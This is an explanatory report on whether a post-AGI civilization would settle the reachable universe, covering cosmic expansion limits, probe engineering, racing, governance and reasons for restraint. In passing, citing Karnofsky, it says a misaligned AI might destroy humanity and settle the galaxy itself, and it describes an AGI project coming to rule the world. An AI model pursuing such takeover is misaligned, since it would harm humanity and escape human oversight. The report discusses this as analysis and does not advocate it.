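# Will a post-AGI civilization settle and use most reachable cosmic resources?

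## What "reachable" and "use" mean, and why the amount used matters

A post-AGI civilization is a society, run by humans, AIs or both, that has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can do. Nobody knows how far such a society would spread. It might never leave Earth, or it might stop after surrounding the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a large set of collectors that captures most of a star's light. It might fill the Milky Way. Or it might use most of the galaxies that anything leaving now could ever reach, by sending out self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves and other machines from material they find on arrival.

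In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the size of these steps by extending the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the power available to them.

| Extent | Power available, in watts | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity today | 1.2 × 10¹³ | |
| All the sunlight that strikes Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 17,000 |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ | about 2 billion |
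| The Milky Way's starlight | 4 × 10³⁷ | about 100 billion |
| The starlight of every reachable galaxy | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | about 1 billion |

A civilization with a perfect Dyson swarm around the Sun would control about one part in 10²⁰ of the power on the bottom row. One that filled the whole Milky Way would have only a billionth of it. Whether a civilization uses "most" reachable resources therefore depends almost entirely on whether it crosses between galaxies.

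### Reaching, settling, using and waiting

A probe reaches a galaxy when it arrives there. Settling the galaxy requires something to stay, maintain itself and build. Using it means putting its matter and energy to some purpose, such as running minds or supporting living people. A civilization could settle a galaxy and still leave most of it unused, for instance by stationing a few machines there and keeping the rest as a nature reserve.

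"Use" also has to be measured against some total, and the sensible one is what the civilization's own technology could exploit. In Ord's inventory, 98 percent of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or intergalactic plasma that may be too thin to collect. The amount of energy available from the rest depends on the method. Stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, while matter spiralling into a black hole radiates 5.7 percent. A civilization that surrounded every star with collectors would therefore gather less than a fiftieth of the energy it might get by feeding the same stars to black holes, if it could build the equipment.

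When a civilization uses its energy may also matter. By Landauer's principle, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe cools as it expands. Ord calculates that in about 500 billion years the background temperature will be a trillionth of what it is now, so the same energy could power a trillion times as much computation. A patient civilization might therefore occupy billions of galaxies but leave them idle for many times the present age of the universe, saving their energy for later. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have questioned whether waiting has this benefit, and Ord treats the gain as an upper bound, since hardware may never work reliably at such low temperatures.

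This report asks whether expansion will happen, which is a separate question from whether it should. Someone can expect expansion while thinking it would be bad. *The Case Against The Stars*, for example, attacks the moral case for space colonization largely because settlers might spread suffering. The moral views of whoever makes the decisions are still evidence about what will happen, because those people or systems will act partly on what they think is valuable.

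### A finite and shrinking reach

The reachable universe is finite because space is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. Gravity binds the Milky Way to the other 54 galaxies of the Local Group, but everything beyond that group is receding. A probe sent to a distant galaxy has to cross both the distance at launch and the distance that expansion adds during the trip.

Cosmologists handle this with comoving distance, which factors out the expansion so that each galaxy keeps a nearly fixed place on a grid. Let a(t) be the scale of space at time t relative to today. Light then covers 1/a(t) light-years of the grid each year, and it makes slower and slower progress as a(t) grows. The farthest that light leaving at time t can ever get is

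r(t) = ∫ c dt′ / a(t′), taken from t to infinity.

On the standard model of cosmology, the scale factor a(t) will eventually double every 12 billion years. As a result, even a spacecraft leaving today at the speed of light could only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years. Ord calls this region the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The observable universe extends to 46.4 billion light-years, so more than 95 percent of its galaxies are already out of reach.

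The reachable radius shrinks by about one light-year a year. About three galaxies move out of reach each year, or one part in 5 billion of the total. A delay of a million years loses about 0.02 percent of the galaxies, and a delay of 100 million years loses about 2 percent. The loss becomes large only with a delay of a billion years, when it reaches 20 percent. After roughly 150 billion years, nothing outside the Local Group remains within reach.

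Speed matters far more than the starting date. A fleet that averages a fraction f of light speed can reach f times the distance light can, and so f³ of the volume. It would reach an eighth of the galaxies at half the speed of light, and a thousandth at a tenth of light speed. To reach half of the 20 billion galaxies, probes would have to average about 79 percent of light speed over billions of years. They would need to reaccelerate along the way, because the expansion of space slows a moving craft relative to the galaxies it passes. A probe that never reaccelerated could lose up to half its range.

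Distance also limits communication with Earth. Only about 2 billion galaxies are close enough for a light-speed traveller to reach them and get a message back to Earth. If a civilization used most of the reachable universe, most of its settlements could never report to Earth what they had done.

These limits depend on what dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, turns out to be. If it weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, the number of reachable galaxies could grow without limit. If it strengthened, expansion might tear galaxies and even atoms apart within a finite time. Ord reports that measurements of the key parameter match the standard model to within about 10 percent but don't rule out the alternatives.

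### The cost of delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) had earlier estimated a different loss from delay, the number of lives that stars could have supported while they burned unused. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around the Milky Way, which has about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ human minds and the supercluster could run 10³⁸ at once. If each mind lives for a century, a century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ for each second of delay.

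Bostrom also gave an estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could host a person. Assuming ten billion biological humans around each star, the total population would be 10²³, and each second of delay would forgo more than 10¹³ lives.

The argument rests on moral assumptions as well as technical ones. It assumes that the lives are worth living, that value adds up across people, so a good life counts for no less because many others exist, and that a life in the far future counts as much as one now. Bostrom thought the conclusion would survive some loosening of the last two assumptions, provided that a significant part of what matters still adds up. He was not predicting that anyone will settle the supercluster. He chose a small region partly because aliens might get to a larger one first, although nobody has yet seen any (the puzzle called the Fermi paradox).

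Bostrom argued that numbers like these are a reason to prioritize safety over haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do today could move the start of colonization by only years or decades. A catastrophe that prevents colonization would lose all the reachable resources. By his estimate, cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. That estimate looks conservative on Ord's figures, which imply that the reachable volume takes about 50 million years to shrink by 1 percent. Ord's figures leave out the fuel that stars burn during the delay, but that loss is trivial if a civilization can get more energy from matter than stars release as light.

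Bostrom allowed an exception for someone who cares only about people who already exist or who will exist anyway. That person has a reason to value speed, because people alive now may die of old age before the benefits arrive.

Later writers often use Bostrom's title phrase differently. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, they typically mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion, for example through human extinction. Expansion can also fail without a disaster. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers both extinction and any outcome that permanently and drastically curtails the potential of Earth-originating life. A contented society that stayed at one star forever would seem to qualify.

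### The small utopia

The philosopher William MacAskill discusses that possibility more fully in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research group Forethought. In the essay on how hard a near-ideal future is to reach, he and Fin Moorhouse call wide settlement of other star systems "feasible, and even likely" if humanity survives. Another essay, *How to make the future better*, states flatly that almost all resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system.

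There is less evidence for feasibility than that confidence suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite *Eternity in Six Hours*, a 2013 engineering study of intergalactic probes by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. The research group Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), praised that study but complained that almost nobody has estimated how long such technologies would take to develop, even with AGI doing the work.

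MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or a little beyond it, free, wonderfully happy and at peace. A galaxy full of equally good lives might contain billions of times as much value. But a society can grow without making its existing members better off, so people in a utopia that could expand but didn't might never want a larger population or notice what they had forgone.

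A toy model shows how one such shortfall can outweigh success elsewhere. Let the value of the future be the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 1/2, so the expected product is (1/2)ᴺ, or about 0.03 for five factors. With five factors, a future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th scores about 0.48. If scale is one of the five, a society that gets the other four perfectly right but uses a hundredth of the available resources scores 0.01.

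Assuming that the five factors are independent makes these numbers much smaller. A society wise enough to get one factor right may well get others right too. If all five always took the same value, the expected product would be 1/6, more than five times as high. A uniform distribution is also a poor fit for scale, because the natural stopping points in Ord's table are many orders of magnitude apart. A civilization that stops at its own star or galaxy scores almost exactly zero on scale, and very few outcomes would score near one half.

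### Does value keep growing?

Whether a small utopia loses almost all achievable value depends on how value grows with resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles. For example, a future is half as good as the best feasible one if it is as good as a fair coin toss between that best future and extinction. They call a future "mostly-great" if it has at least 50 percent of the best feasible value, and "near-best" if it has at least 90 percent.

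On a linear view, each additional galaxy can add as much value as the one before. A near-best future then requires using at least 90 percent of usable resources, and more if any are wasted or put to less than the best use. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's count, which treats all galaxies alike, an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Ord's power figures would put it nearer one billionth, because the Milky Way is brighter than most galaxies, but both fractions are far below 90 percent.

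MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that, on a linear view, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find this absurd and conclude that value must level off as a civilization uses more resources. If one well-used galaxy secured 95 percent of all possible value, the other 20 billion together would add only five percentage points, and a civilization could leave nearly everything untouched with little loss of moral value.

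However, a ceiling on value makes scale unimportant only if the ceiling is low and applies to the difference humanity makes. If it applies instead to the value of the whole universe, and the universe holds vast numbers of alien civilizations beyond anyone's horizon, then humanity adds only a tiny part of the total. Over so small a change the value curve is nearly straight, so the value humanity adds is still roughly proportional to the resources it uses.

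Even then, the result can depend on how bad things are counted. Suppose goods and bads level off separately, at the same rate, and one star system of happy lives gets more than halfway to the ceiling. One star system of misery would then get more than halfway to the floor, so in a civilization of 10²² stars, a single bad one would rule out a mostly-great future. On such a view, a second galaxy adds little good and doubles the number of places where something could go terribly wrong. Subtracting bads from goods before applying the ceiling avoids this, but then a tiny shift in the balance across millions of galaxies can move the future from no better than extinction to near-best. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that implausible, and they conclude that most plausible views make a near-ideal future hard to reach, though for different reasons.

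The forecast depends on which of these views the people or AIs in charge actually hold. If they value resources linearly, they have a reason to keep expanding to the last reachable galaxy. If the value they place on resources levels off at one star or one galaxy, they would need another reason to go further, such as fear of rivals.

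## Why many expect fast and nearly complete expansion

People who expect near-total expansion usually think that a society with one star's energy could easily send probes to every galaxy within reach, and that somebody in that society would want to. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, made the engineering case that MacAskill and others still cite. They used exploratory engineering, which means looking for designs that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build.

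Many who expect fast and nearly complete expansion assume that people will eventually be able to do deliberately anything that happens in nature, and to automate any task that anyone can perform. Cells already copy themselves and brains already think, so self-replicating machines and AI should be possible. Automation would then make the size of a project a minor obstacle, because machines that build more machines could take a planet apart with enough energy and time. A post-AGI civilization would have the AI by definition, but it would still have to develop the self-replicating machines.

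### From a 30-gram replicator to a fleet

Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes as an upper limit for the replicator, the part of the probe that copies itself on arrival. That figure comes from a 1980 design that would have needed 500 years to make one copy. They think 30 grams is more realistic. An acorn can weigh one gram and still grow into an oak. DNA can store about 10²¹ bits per gram, so the AI and its blueprints might weigh only a few grams. Copying itself on a bare asteroid would be harder for a replicator than growing in soil, water and air is for an acorn, but Armstrong and Sandberg reply that a replicator could carry tools that no plant has, such as lasers.

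The replicator has to stop when it arrives, and they assume that it brakes with a rocket. The relativistic rocket equation gives the mass required:

m₀ = m₁ × exp[ artanh(Δv/c) ÷ (Isp/c) ]

Here m₀ is the mass at launch, m₁ is the mass left after braking, Δv is the speed to lose, and Isp/c is the engine's specific impulse (the push it gets from each unit of fuel) as a fraction of light speed. For a fission engine, Isp/c is 0.0397. To brake from half the speed of light, m₀/m₁ must be exp(artanh(0.5)/0.0397), or about a million, so 30 grams at the destination requires about 31 tonnes at launch.

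The mass a fission rocket needs for braking grows exponentially with the probe's speed. Braking from 80 percent of light speed would take 32 million tonnes, and braking from 99 percent would take more mass than Jupiter has. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore give their faster probes fusion or antimatter engines.

Dust is the main danger to probes in transit. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. If a probe with cross-section A travels a distance d through space containing ρ dangerous grains per unit volume, then exp(dAρ) probes must be launched for one to be likely to arrive. For the farthest galaxies this comes to about 31, which they round up to 40. For the slower fleets they assume two probes per galaxy.

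The probes leave from fixed launchers such as coilguns, which push objects with magnetic fields, because a rocket that also had to accelerate itself would need far more fuel. A Dyson swarm made from Mercury supplies the power. Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels. A tenth of the captured energy is used to launch material into space, half of that material becomes new collectors, and processing takes five years. On these figures, each square kilometre of collectors can launch the material for roughly a hundred more every year. Dismantling the whole planet takes 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

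With a swarm that captures a third of the Sun's output and launchers that are 50 percent efficient, the fleets compare as follows.

| Braking engine | Speed, share of light speed | Probe mass | Range, billion light-years | Galaxies in range | Share of reachable volume | Launch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 116 million | 2% | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 762 million | 12% | 6 hours |
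| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 65% | 2.3 hours |

The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies. Each volume share is the volume within a given range divided by the volume within 15.4 billion light-years, the distance light could cover under the cosmological figures Armstrong and Sandberg used.

The six hours in the title apply to the fusion fleet, which would reach only about an eighth of the reachable volume. Reaching most of it would require either antimatter or stops along the way. Sandberg (2018) reports in *Space races* that stopping to relaunch once every billion years would extend the range of a probe traveling at 80 percent of light speed by 60 percent, which would let the fusion fleet reach about half the volume. Replicators that had already built new swarms could do the relaunching, and they would also send probes to the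 other stars in their own galaxies.

### The weakest steps

Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and dust as the most vulnerable parts of the design. They assume that a fission engine captures 90 percent of the theoretical maximum energy, although they say reactors of their day captured only somewhat more than 50 percent. At 50 percent, the probe's mass would rise from 31 tonnes to about 3,500 tonnes. The engine also has to consume its own structure as fuel until only 30 grams remain, and they don't explain how a fission reactor could keep running at that size.

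Even so, energy is so plentiful that neither problem would rule out the launch. Launching the 3,500-tonne probes would take about two days instead of 30 minutes. If a tonne of dead weight remained after braking, the launch would take about two years. Depending on the engine, the 500-tonne replicator would take between 900 and 11,400 years to launch, which is still short on a cosmic scale.

Probes may also be able to brake without a rocket. Gould (2022), in *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"*, calculated that a close pass by a small black hole near the centre of the Milky Way could fling a probe towards the Andromeda galaxy at a tenth of light speed. A similar pass at the other end would stop it. The aim would have to be accurate to about a kilometre. At that speed, though, a probe could get to very few of the reachable galaxies.

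Dust is a bigger threat to the plan, because the number of spare probes needed also grows exponentially with the number of dangerous grains. If there were ten times as many of these grains, the fastest fleet would need over 700 trillion probes for each of the farthest galaxies. The estimate also assumes that a probe has a cross-section of one square centimetre. With that cross-section, 35 tonnes of solid uranium would form a needle about 18 kilometres long.

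Later work eases part of this worry. Sandberg found that heavy probes can survive much larger impacts, so braking usually limits them more than dust does. But he also noted newer evidence that space may contain more large grains than the standard models allowed. A probe crossing a galaxy at 87 percent of light speed would also be hit by protons delivering about 46 kilowatts per square metre. Shielding might handle the proton bombardment at moderate speeds.

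Reliability has had less attention. Gould's probe would have to work after 25 million years in flight, and the longest trips in the table last billions of years. The Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, have been flying for less than 50 years. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, let alone one that can do so after a billion years of radiation damage. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that some fundamental limit on automation or durability might exist, but they see no theoretical reason to expect one.

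### How soon a swarm might exist

In 80,000 Hours' 2024 interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the independent researcher Carl Shulman gives an economic reason to expect something like the swarm. Today a new factory is worth little without workers to run it. Once AI and robots can do all the work, growth depends on how fast the whole stock of machines can copy itself. Cyanobacteria can double in as little as 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days, so physics permits very fast copying. The best solar panels already take only about two-thirds of a year to generate the energy used to make them. Shulman thinks another tenfold improvement or so could let energy production double every month.

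Getting from humanity's present power use to the Sun's whole output requires about 45 doublings, which would take 45 years at one doubling a year and under four years at one a month. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings. Organisms such as pond weed show that fast copying is possible, but an industrial economy can grow only as fast as its slowest essential part, and a chip factory is much harder to copy than a plant.

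Shulman also expects strong pressure on countries that hold back. If the United States restricted construction and the United Arab Emirates allowed it, the Emirates could become vastly richer and might gain a military advantage. The United States would then have reason to change its rules.

This pressure could plausibly lead a civilization to build a Dyson swarm, but it is a much weaker reason to settle other galaxies. An investor who paid for a probe to a galaxy a billion light-years away would wait over two billion years for any return, and nothing could ever return from most reachable galaxies. Anyone who launches probes to other galaxies will probably need a motive other than profit.

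### One willing faction

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that only a few people need a motive to expand. A civilization stays home only if everyone able to launch a fleet either chooses not to or is stopped. They list people who might want to go, including utilitarians who hope to fill the universe with good lives, space enthusiasts, some religious groups, and dissidents or criminals trying to escape a dominant power. As a society's energy supply grows, smaller and smaller groups have enough energy to launch a fleet.

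Suppose 1,000 groups were able to launch, and each had a 1 percent chance of choosing to. If their choices were independent, the chance that none would launch would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But their choices might be far from independent if the groups shared a culture or lived under one government that controlled every launcher. There might then be effectively one chance of a launch instead of 1,000.

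A government that wanted to prevent escape might itself have to expand. Some fugitives could flee too fast for anyone to catch, so the surest way to stop them would be to reach other galaxies first. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine "police probes" that sit quietly in most of the universe and block unauthorized settlers. They think fear of aliens could lead to the same policy. Either way, a civilization could have machines in nearly every reachable galaxy while using almost none of the resources there.

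The argument from a single faction supports wide settlement better than it supports full use of resources. A faction that wants to fill galaxies with happy people has a reason to use what it finds, but one that only wants to be left alone may need very little.

### Keeping what one takes

The incentive to settle early depends on whether settlers can hold what they claim. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill discusses the case of defence dominance, where holding a star system takes far fewer resources than conquering it. If this advantage is strong, the first groups to receive star systems could keep them indefinitely, apart from whatever they trade or give away. Under a "finders keepers" rule, whoever had the most power when settlement began would control nearly all resources from then on. An auction would instead favour whoever was richest at that time.

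MacAskill adds that the contest could begin soon after an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, because the launches need only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours. People who would otherwise be willing to wait a million years might then hurry, because waiting would mean losing the galaxies to a rival.

One reason claims might hold, according to Sandberg, is that a defender able to convert matter into energy could threaten to destroy everything in a system before an invader took it. This would deter an invader who wants the resources, since the attack would use resources and gain none, but not one who wants to eliminate the defender. MacAskill acknowledges that on Earth, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone invented better means of attack. Defenders could keep their advantage for longer between stars if civilizations eventually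 run out of major inventions, but nobody has direct evidence about warfare at that scale.

If defence dominance holds, it also makes staying small safer, because a society with one well-defended star would have less to fear from a neighbour with a billion galaxies. The small society would give up the chance to own those galaxies, but that matters only if it wanted them.

### Racing and the cosmic commons

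A race for permanent claims could waste much of the resources being claimed. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled a wave of settlers moving outward, with each colony growing for a while and then sending out "seeds" to found others. He assumed that settlers vary in their values, that colonies act independently, that nobody enforces property rights over empty systems, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

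Suppose each colony at the front founds, on average, more than one successful new colony. Some settlers could then leave earlier or fly farther, accept more failures, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This would continue until, on average, only one of the seeds each leading colony launches survives to found another, at which point the leading settlers move as fast as they can without dying out. Hanson's *The Great Filter* argues more simply that settlers who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered.

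Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers at the front take whatever supports rapid growth and move on. In his model, they leave behind large quiet regions with vast unused resources, so fast expansion doesn't guarantee that a civilization uses most of what it reaches. Hanson noted that slower waves of settlers with different preferences might follow and use the rest, but his analysis mostly left this possibility out.

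Armstrong and Sandberg's plan leaves little time for this kind of selection. If one solar system launches probes directly to every galaxy, two or three generations of replicators can settle nearly every star. The values of whoever launches first would then matter far more than any later competition between colonies. The essay *Relativistic Colonization* proposes a method it considers more efficient and plausible than launching everything from one system, and describes Hanson's model as closer in many respects. Hanson's process has more opportunity to operate when an expansion makes more stops.

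Sandberg studied the race and found less waste than Hanson had. If two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins, because it can send faster probes to all the same targets. Launching immediately may be a mistake. In one of his examples, a group uses 80 percent of a solar system's resources to reach a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. A poorer group would need 361 years to fly there directly, but it can arrive in 214 if it first gathers resources from nearby stars. Over a billion light-years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes the probes one part in a billion faster.

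The resources a fleet burns for speed are also small compared with those it can reach, so Sandberg concluded that a race need not consume much of the universe. He made exceptions for rivals already at the speed limit, who might launch huge numbers of probes, each with a small chance of winning, and for conflicts that lead people to burn resources they could have used far more efficiently later. Settlers in distant galaxies also can't coordinate, so bad rules set before they separate could cause lasting waste.

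### How confident the forecasts are

Not all writers who take expansion seriously think it is probable. In his 2021 essay *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Holden Karnofsky compares three views of whether humanity or its digital descendants will fill the Milky Way. He thinks AI could make this possible within the century. A "conservative" might think it is 100,000 years away, but the two dates are indistinguishable on a timeline of the galaxy's history. A "skeptic" thinks it will never happen, perhaps because the technology is impossible, because nobody wants to go, or because those who don't want to go stop those who do.

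Karnofsky gives the sceptical possibilities a combined probability of more than 50 percent, so he considers galaxy-wide settlement less likely than not. He argues that dismissing the prospect would take extraordinary confidence. That is a good argument against treating expansion as a fantasy, but it does little to show that expansion is likely. His essay is also mainly about the Milky Way, which contains a tiny part of the reachable resources.

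He also observes that a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals incompatible with human survival, might settle the galaxy itself after destroying humanity. A forecast of expansion therefore doesn't depend on humans staying in charge.

### Sharing instead of fighting

Expansion could also result from a bargain. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler described "Paretotopia", a range of futures in which nearly everyone does much better than today. He assumed that people value resources roughly logarithmically, so that each doubling adds about the same value.

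If utility is logarithmic, rivals have less reason to risk an equal share for a bigger one when total resources can grow more. Suppose two rivals each hold half of everything and the total grows a thousandfold. If they share equally, each gains ln(1,000), or 6.9 units of utility. If one grabs 90 percent, it gains ln(1,800), or 7.5. If a failed grab leaves both where they started, the attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 92 percent. With growth of just 50 percent, a 41 percent chance would be enough.

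This result depends heavily on the assumption that value grows with the logarithm of resources. A rival who values resources linearly should try to seize them whenever its chance of success exceeds about 56 percent. Such a rival also has the most reason to keep expanding, so those keenest to expand may find sharing least attractive. Rivals could still avoid the losses of a war by dividing the galaxies according to each side's chance of winning.

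Growth does less to ease conflict between rivals who care about relative position. If each side cares only about the ratio of its holdings to the other's, growth doesn't ease the conflict at all, because a 90 to 10 split is just as tempting after a thousandfold expansion as before it. If each side instead gives equal weight to the logarithm of that ratio and the logarithm of its own holdings, the chance of success needed to justify a grab falls from 92 percent to about 71 percent.

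Drexler suggested making everyone richer while preserving their rank, so that billionaires build starships and the world's poor have orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy people who fear losing their place, but not two powers that both insist on being first. In a 2024 essay, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he conceded that the wish for power over others remains a problem, and he tied it to security. He believes good enough defences can keep one side's greater wealth from threatening the other, but he didn't work out how. Without such defences, even a power with no interest in status would have to care about its relative share.

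The argument still holds if rivals care moderately about status, but it fails if they care about little else. Such rivals might still expand, by racing instead of sharing. But if only the ratio of their resources matters, both could also stay home and be no worse off, provided each could be sure the other wasn't secretly preparing to launch.

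## Why a civilization might hold back, and whether restraint could last

People who could settle the universe might decline because they don't care to go or because they think nobody should. Since one willing faction could launch a fleet on its own, indifference keeps a civilization small only if almost everyone shares it. A belief that expansion is dangerous can restrain a civilization with less agreement, because those who hold it have a reason to stop everyone else.

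### Contentment and impatience

An equal share of the Sun's output would give each of eight billion people thousands of times the power that all of humanity uses today. Many people might find that enough, and it is reasonable to expect that most would never want a second galaxy. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critique of one plan for dividing up space, argues that people may still want more years of life after they have all the mansions they want. The number of years a mind can run grows roughly in proportion to the energy it has, so someone who wants to live as long as physics permits would always have a use for more stars.

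Impatience also works against settlement. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away. If people value a benefit 0.001 percent less for each year they have to wait, a benefit there is worth about one 70-billionth of the same benefit today. A galaxy a billion light-years away would keep half its value only at a discount rate below 0.00000007 percent a year. Almost nobody who discounts the future at all would fund such a trip, but they would also have little reason to stop a neighbour from making it.

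### Colonies that nobody can govern

Hanson forecasts that a world government will want to stop everyone from settling distant space. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he imagines a strong government, a few centuries from now, that limits population growth, economic competition and changes in people's values. An independent colony could drop these limits, and its industries might then outcompete those at home. Its independence would also lower the standing of the central rulers. The rulers could try to govern it from a distance, but messages would take years, and including colonists in decisions would slow everything down. A single colony that broke away and began to expand could undo the government's success everywhere else. Hanson thinks rulers may therefore ban settlement beyond some manageable distance.

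In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson calls a stable, restrictive world government the biggest long-run obstacle to spreading out. He extrapolates from two trends: world culture is merging, and states are becoming more capable and more centralized. Once invention runs out, such a government would no longer need to adapt, only to keep control of Earth. He also considers expeditions that leave under permanent control from home, but thinks these would be extremely hard to arrange. He means the forecast as a warning. He would prefer free colonies, although he concedes that their strange and powerful descendants might contest control of Earth.

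A government with these worries might prefer to send machines to harvest other stars and ship the resources home, without founding any settlement that could govern itself. Hauling matter or energy between stars wastes some of it, but rulers might accept the waste in return for control. This policy would leave most resources untouched, because about nine-tenths of the reachable galaxies are too far away for the machines to send anything back.

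### War, accidents and suffering

The political scientist Daniel Deudney recommends restraint. According to Crawford's *Brightening the Skies*, Deudney's book *Dark Skies* argues that moving into space would create unacceptable risks for civilization and perhaps for the human species, especially from wars between planets. Centauri Dreams' *Dark Skies* (2020), a review of the book, replies that any technology can do great good or great harm, depending on its users' intentions and wisdom.

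Distance makes it harder to keep the peace. The Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* compares a cosmic government to a police force that turns up three weeks after a robbery. Help would arrive years late between stars, and could arrive millions of years late between galaxies. Settlements could do without a common police force if defence were much easier than attack, so the argument for holding back to avoid war depends heavily on the balance between attack and defence, which is unknown.

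Even a good defence would not help against a disaster that destroys everything. Jordan Stone has catalogued ways one reckless civilization might destroy itself and all the others, an idea called the vulnerable universe hypothesis. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives the example of false vacuum decay, in which empty space would collapse into a more stable state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle it reached. Nobody knows whether this is physically possible. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that a technologically mature civilization could trigger it deliberately.

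If it is possible, the danger grows with the number of settlements. Suppose each settled star system has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of setting off such a disaster. One system would probably be safe for hundreds of billions of centuries. With 100 billion systems, the chance that at least one triggers it within a thousand years is about 63 percent. This assumes that the systems act independently. If every colony ran AIs whose shared, stable values ruled out the experiment, adding colonies might add very little risk. The most distant galaxies would eventually be safe, because the expansion of space would carry them away faster than the collapse could spread.

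Brian Tomasik and Magnus Vinding, writers who give priority to preventing suffering, object on moral grounds that more settlements could mean more minds in distress, whether in computer simulations or among wild animals on newly habitable planets. The usual reply is that expansion would also multiply good lives, possibly by much more. Tomasik and Vinding answer that happiness for some doesn't make up for extreme suffering in others, and that nobody is harmed when an empty galaxy stays empty. People who think enough joy can outweigh suffering will reject this argument.

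Even people who accept the objection may not try to prevent expansion. Tomasik has suggested that they let others pursue their plans in space in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering. Such a bargain would change what settlers do with the galaxies without reducing the number they settle.

### How long a ban would have to last

A ban would have to last a very long time to make much difference to the total. Even a billion-year ban would lose only a fifth of the galaxies. For a government to have an even chance of maintaining a ban that long, the risk that it falls or lifts the ban would have to stay below about one in 1.4 billion a year.

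No human institution has shown anything like that stability. Hanson expects that if today's civilization fell, its successors would continue the same trends. But every gap between governments would give somebody a chance to leave, and a society that already had a Dyson swarm could launch a fleet within hours.

AI might make a government far more durable. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build AGI could come to rule the world. The project would decide whose instructions its systems follow, and if those systems soon became superintelligent, its governing board might have more power than any state. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill warns that AGI could make commitments binding indefinitely. An AI doesn't grow old, and many copies could check one another for errors, so it might keep a policy in force much longer than any dynasty could, whether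 that policy was restraint or expansion.

### What space law permits

Existing law does not ban countries from settling space or using its resources. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has 110 parties, including every country able to reach space. Under Article II, space "is not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty", by use or occupation, or by any other means. As Haqq-Misra (2023) explains in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, a country may still land on another world, build a lasting settlement there and use local resources, provided it doesn't claim the territory. The same rule applies around other stars. Under Article VIII, countries also keep jurisdiction over the objects and people they launch. A country could therefore fill a star system with its own machines without owning any territory there.

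Space lawyers disagree about who owns extracted material. *Meteoroid Stream Formation Due to the Extraction of Space Resources from Asteroids* (2019) describes the dispute. Some experts read the ban on appropriation broadly, because international law requires parties to interpret a treaty in light of its purpose. Others compare space to the high seas, where ships may keep the fish they catch although no country owns the water.

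National laws favour the second view. *The Role of NewSpace in Furthering Canadian Astronomy* (2019) reports that a 2015 US law gives American citizens the right to own and sell resources from space. Luxembourg has also authorized space mining. The Artemis Accords, principles that the United States and partner countries began signing in 2020, state that extracting resources does not inherently count as national appropriation. According to Haqq-Misra, the Accords are not necessarily legally binding.

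The comparison with fishing is weaker for a Dyson swarm, because a company that dismantled Mercury to build one would leave no planet for anyone else to use, whereas a fishing fleet leaves the ocean in place. MacAskill thinks it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty.

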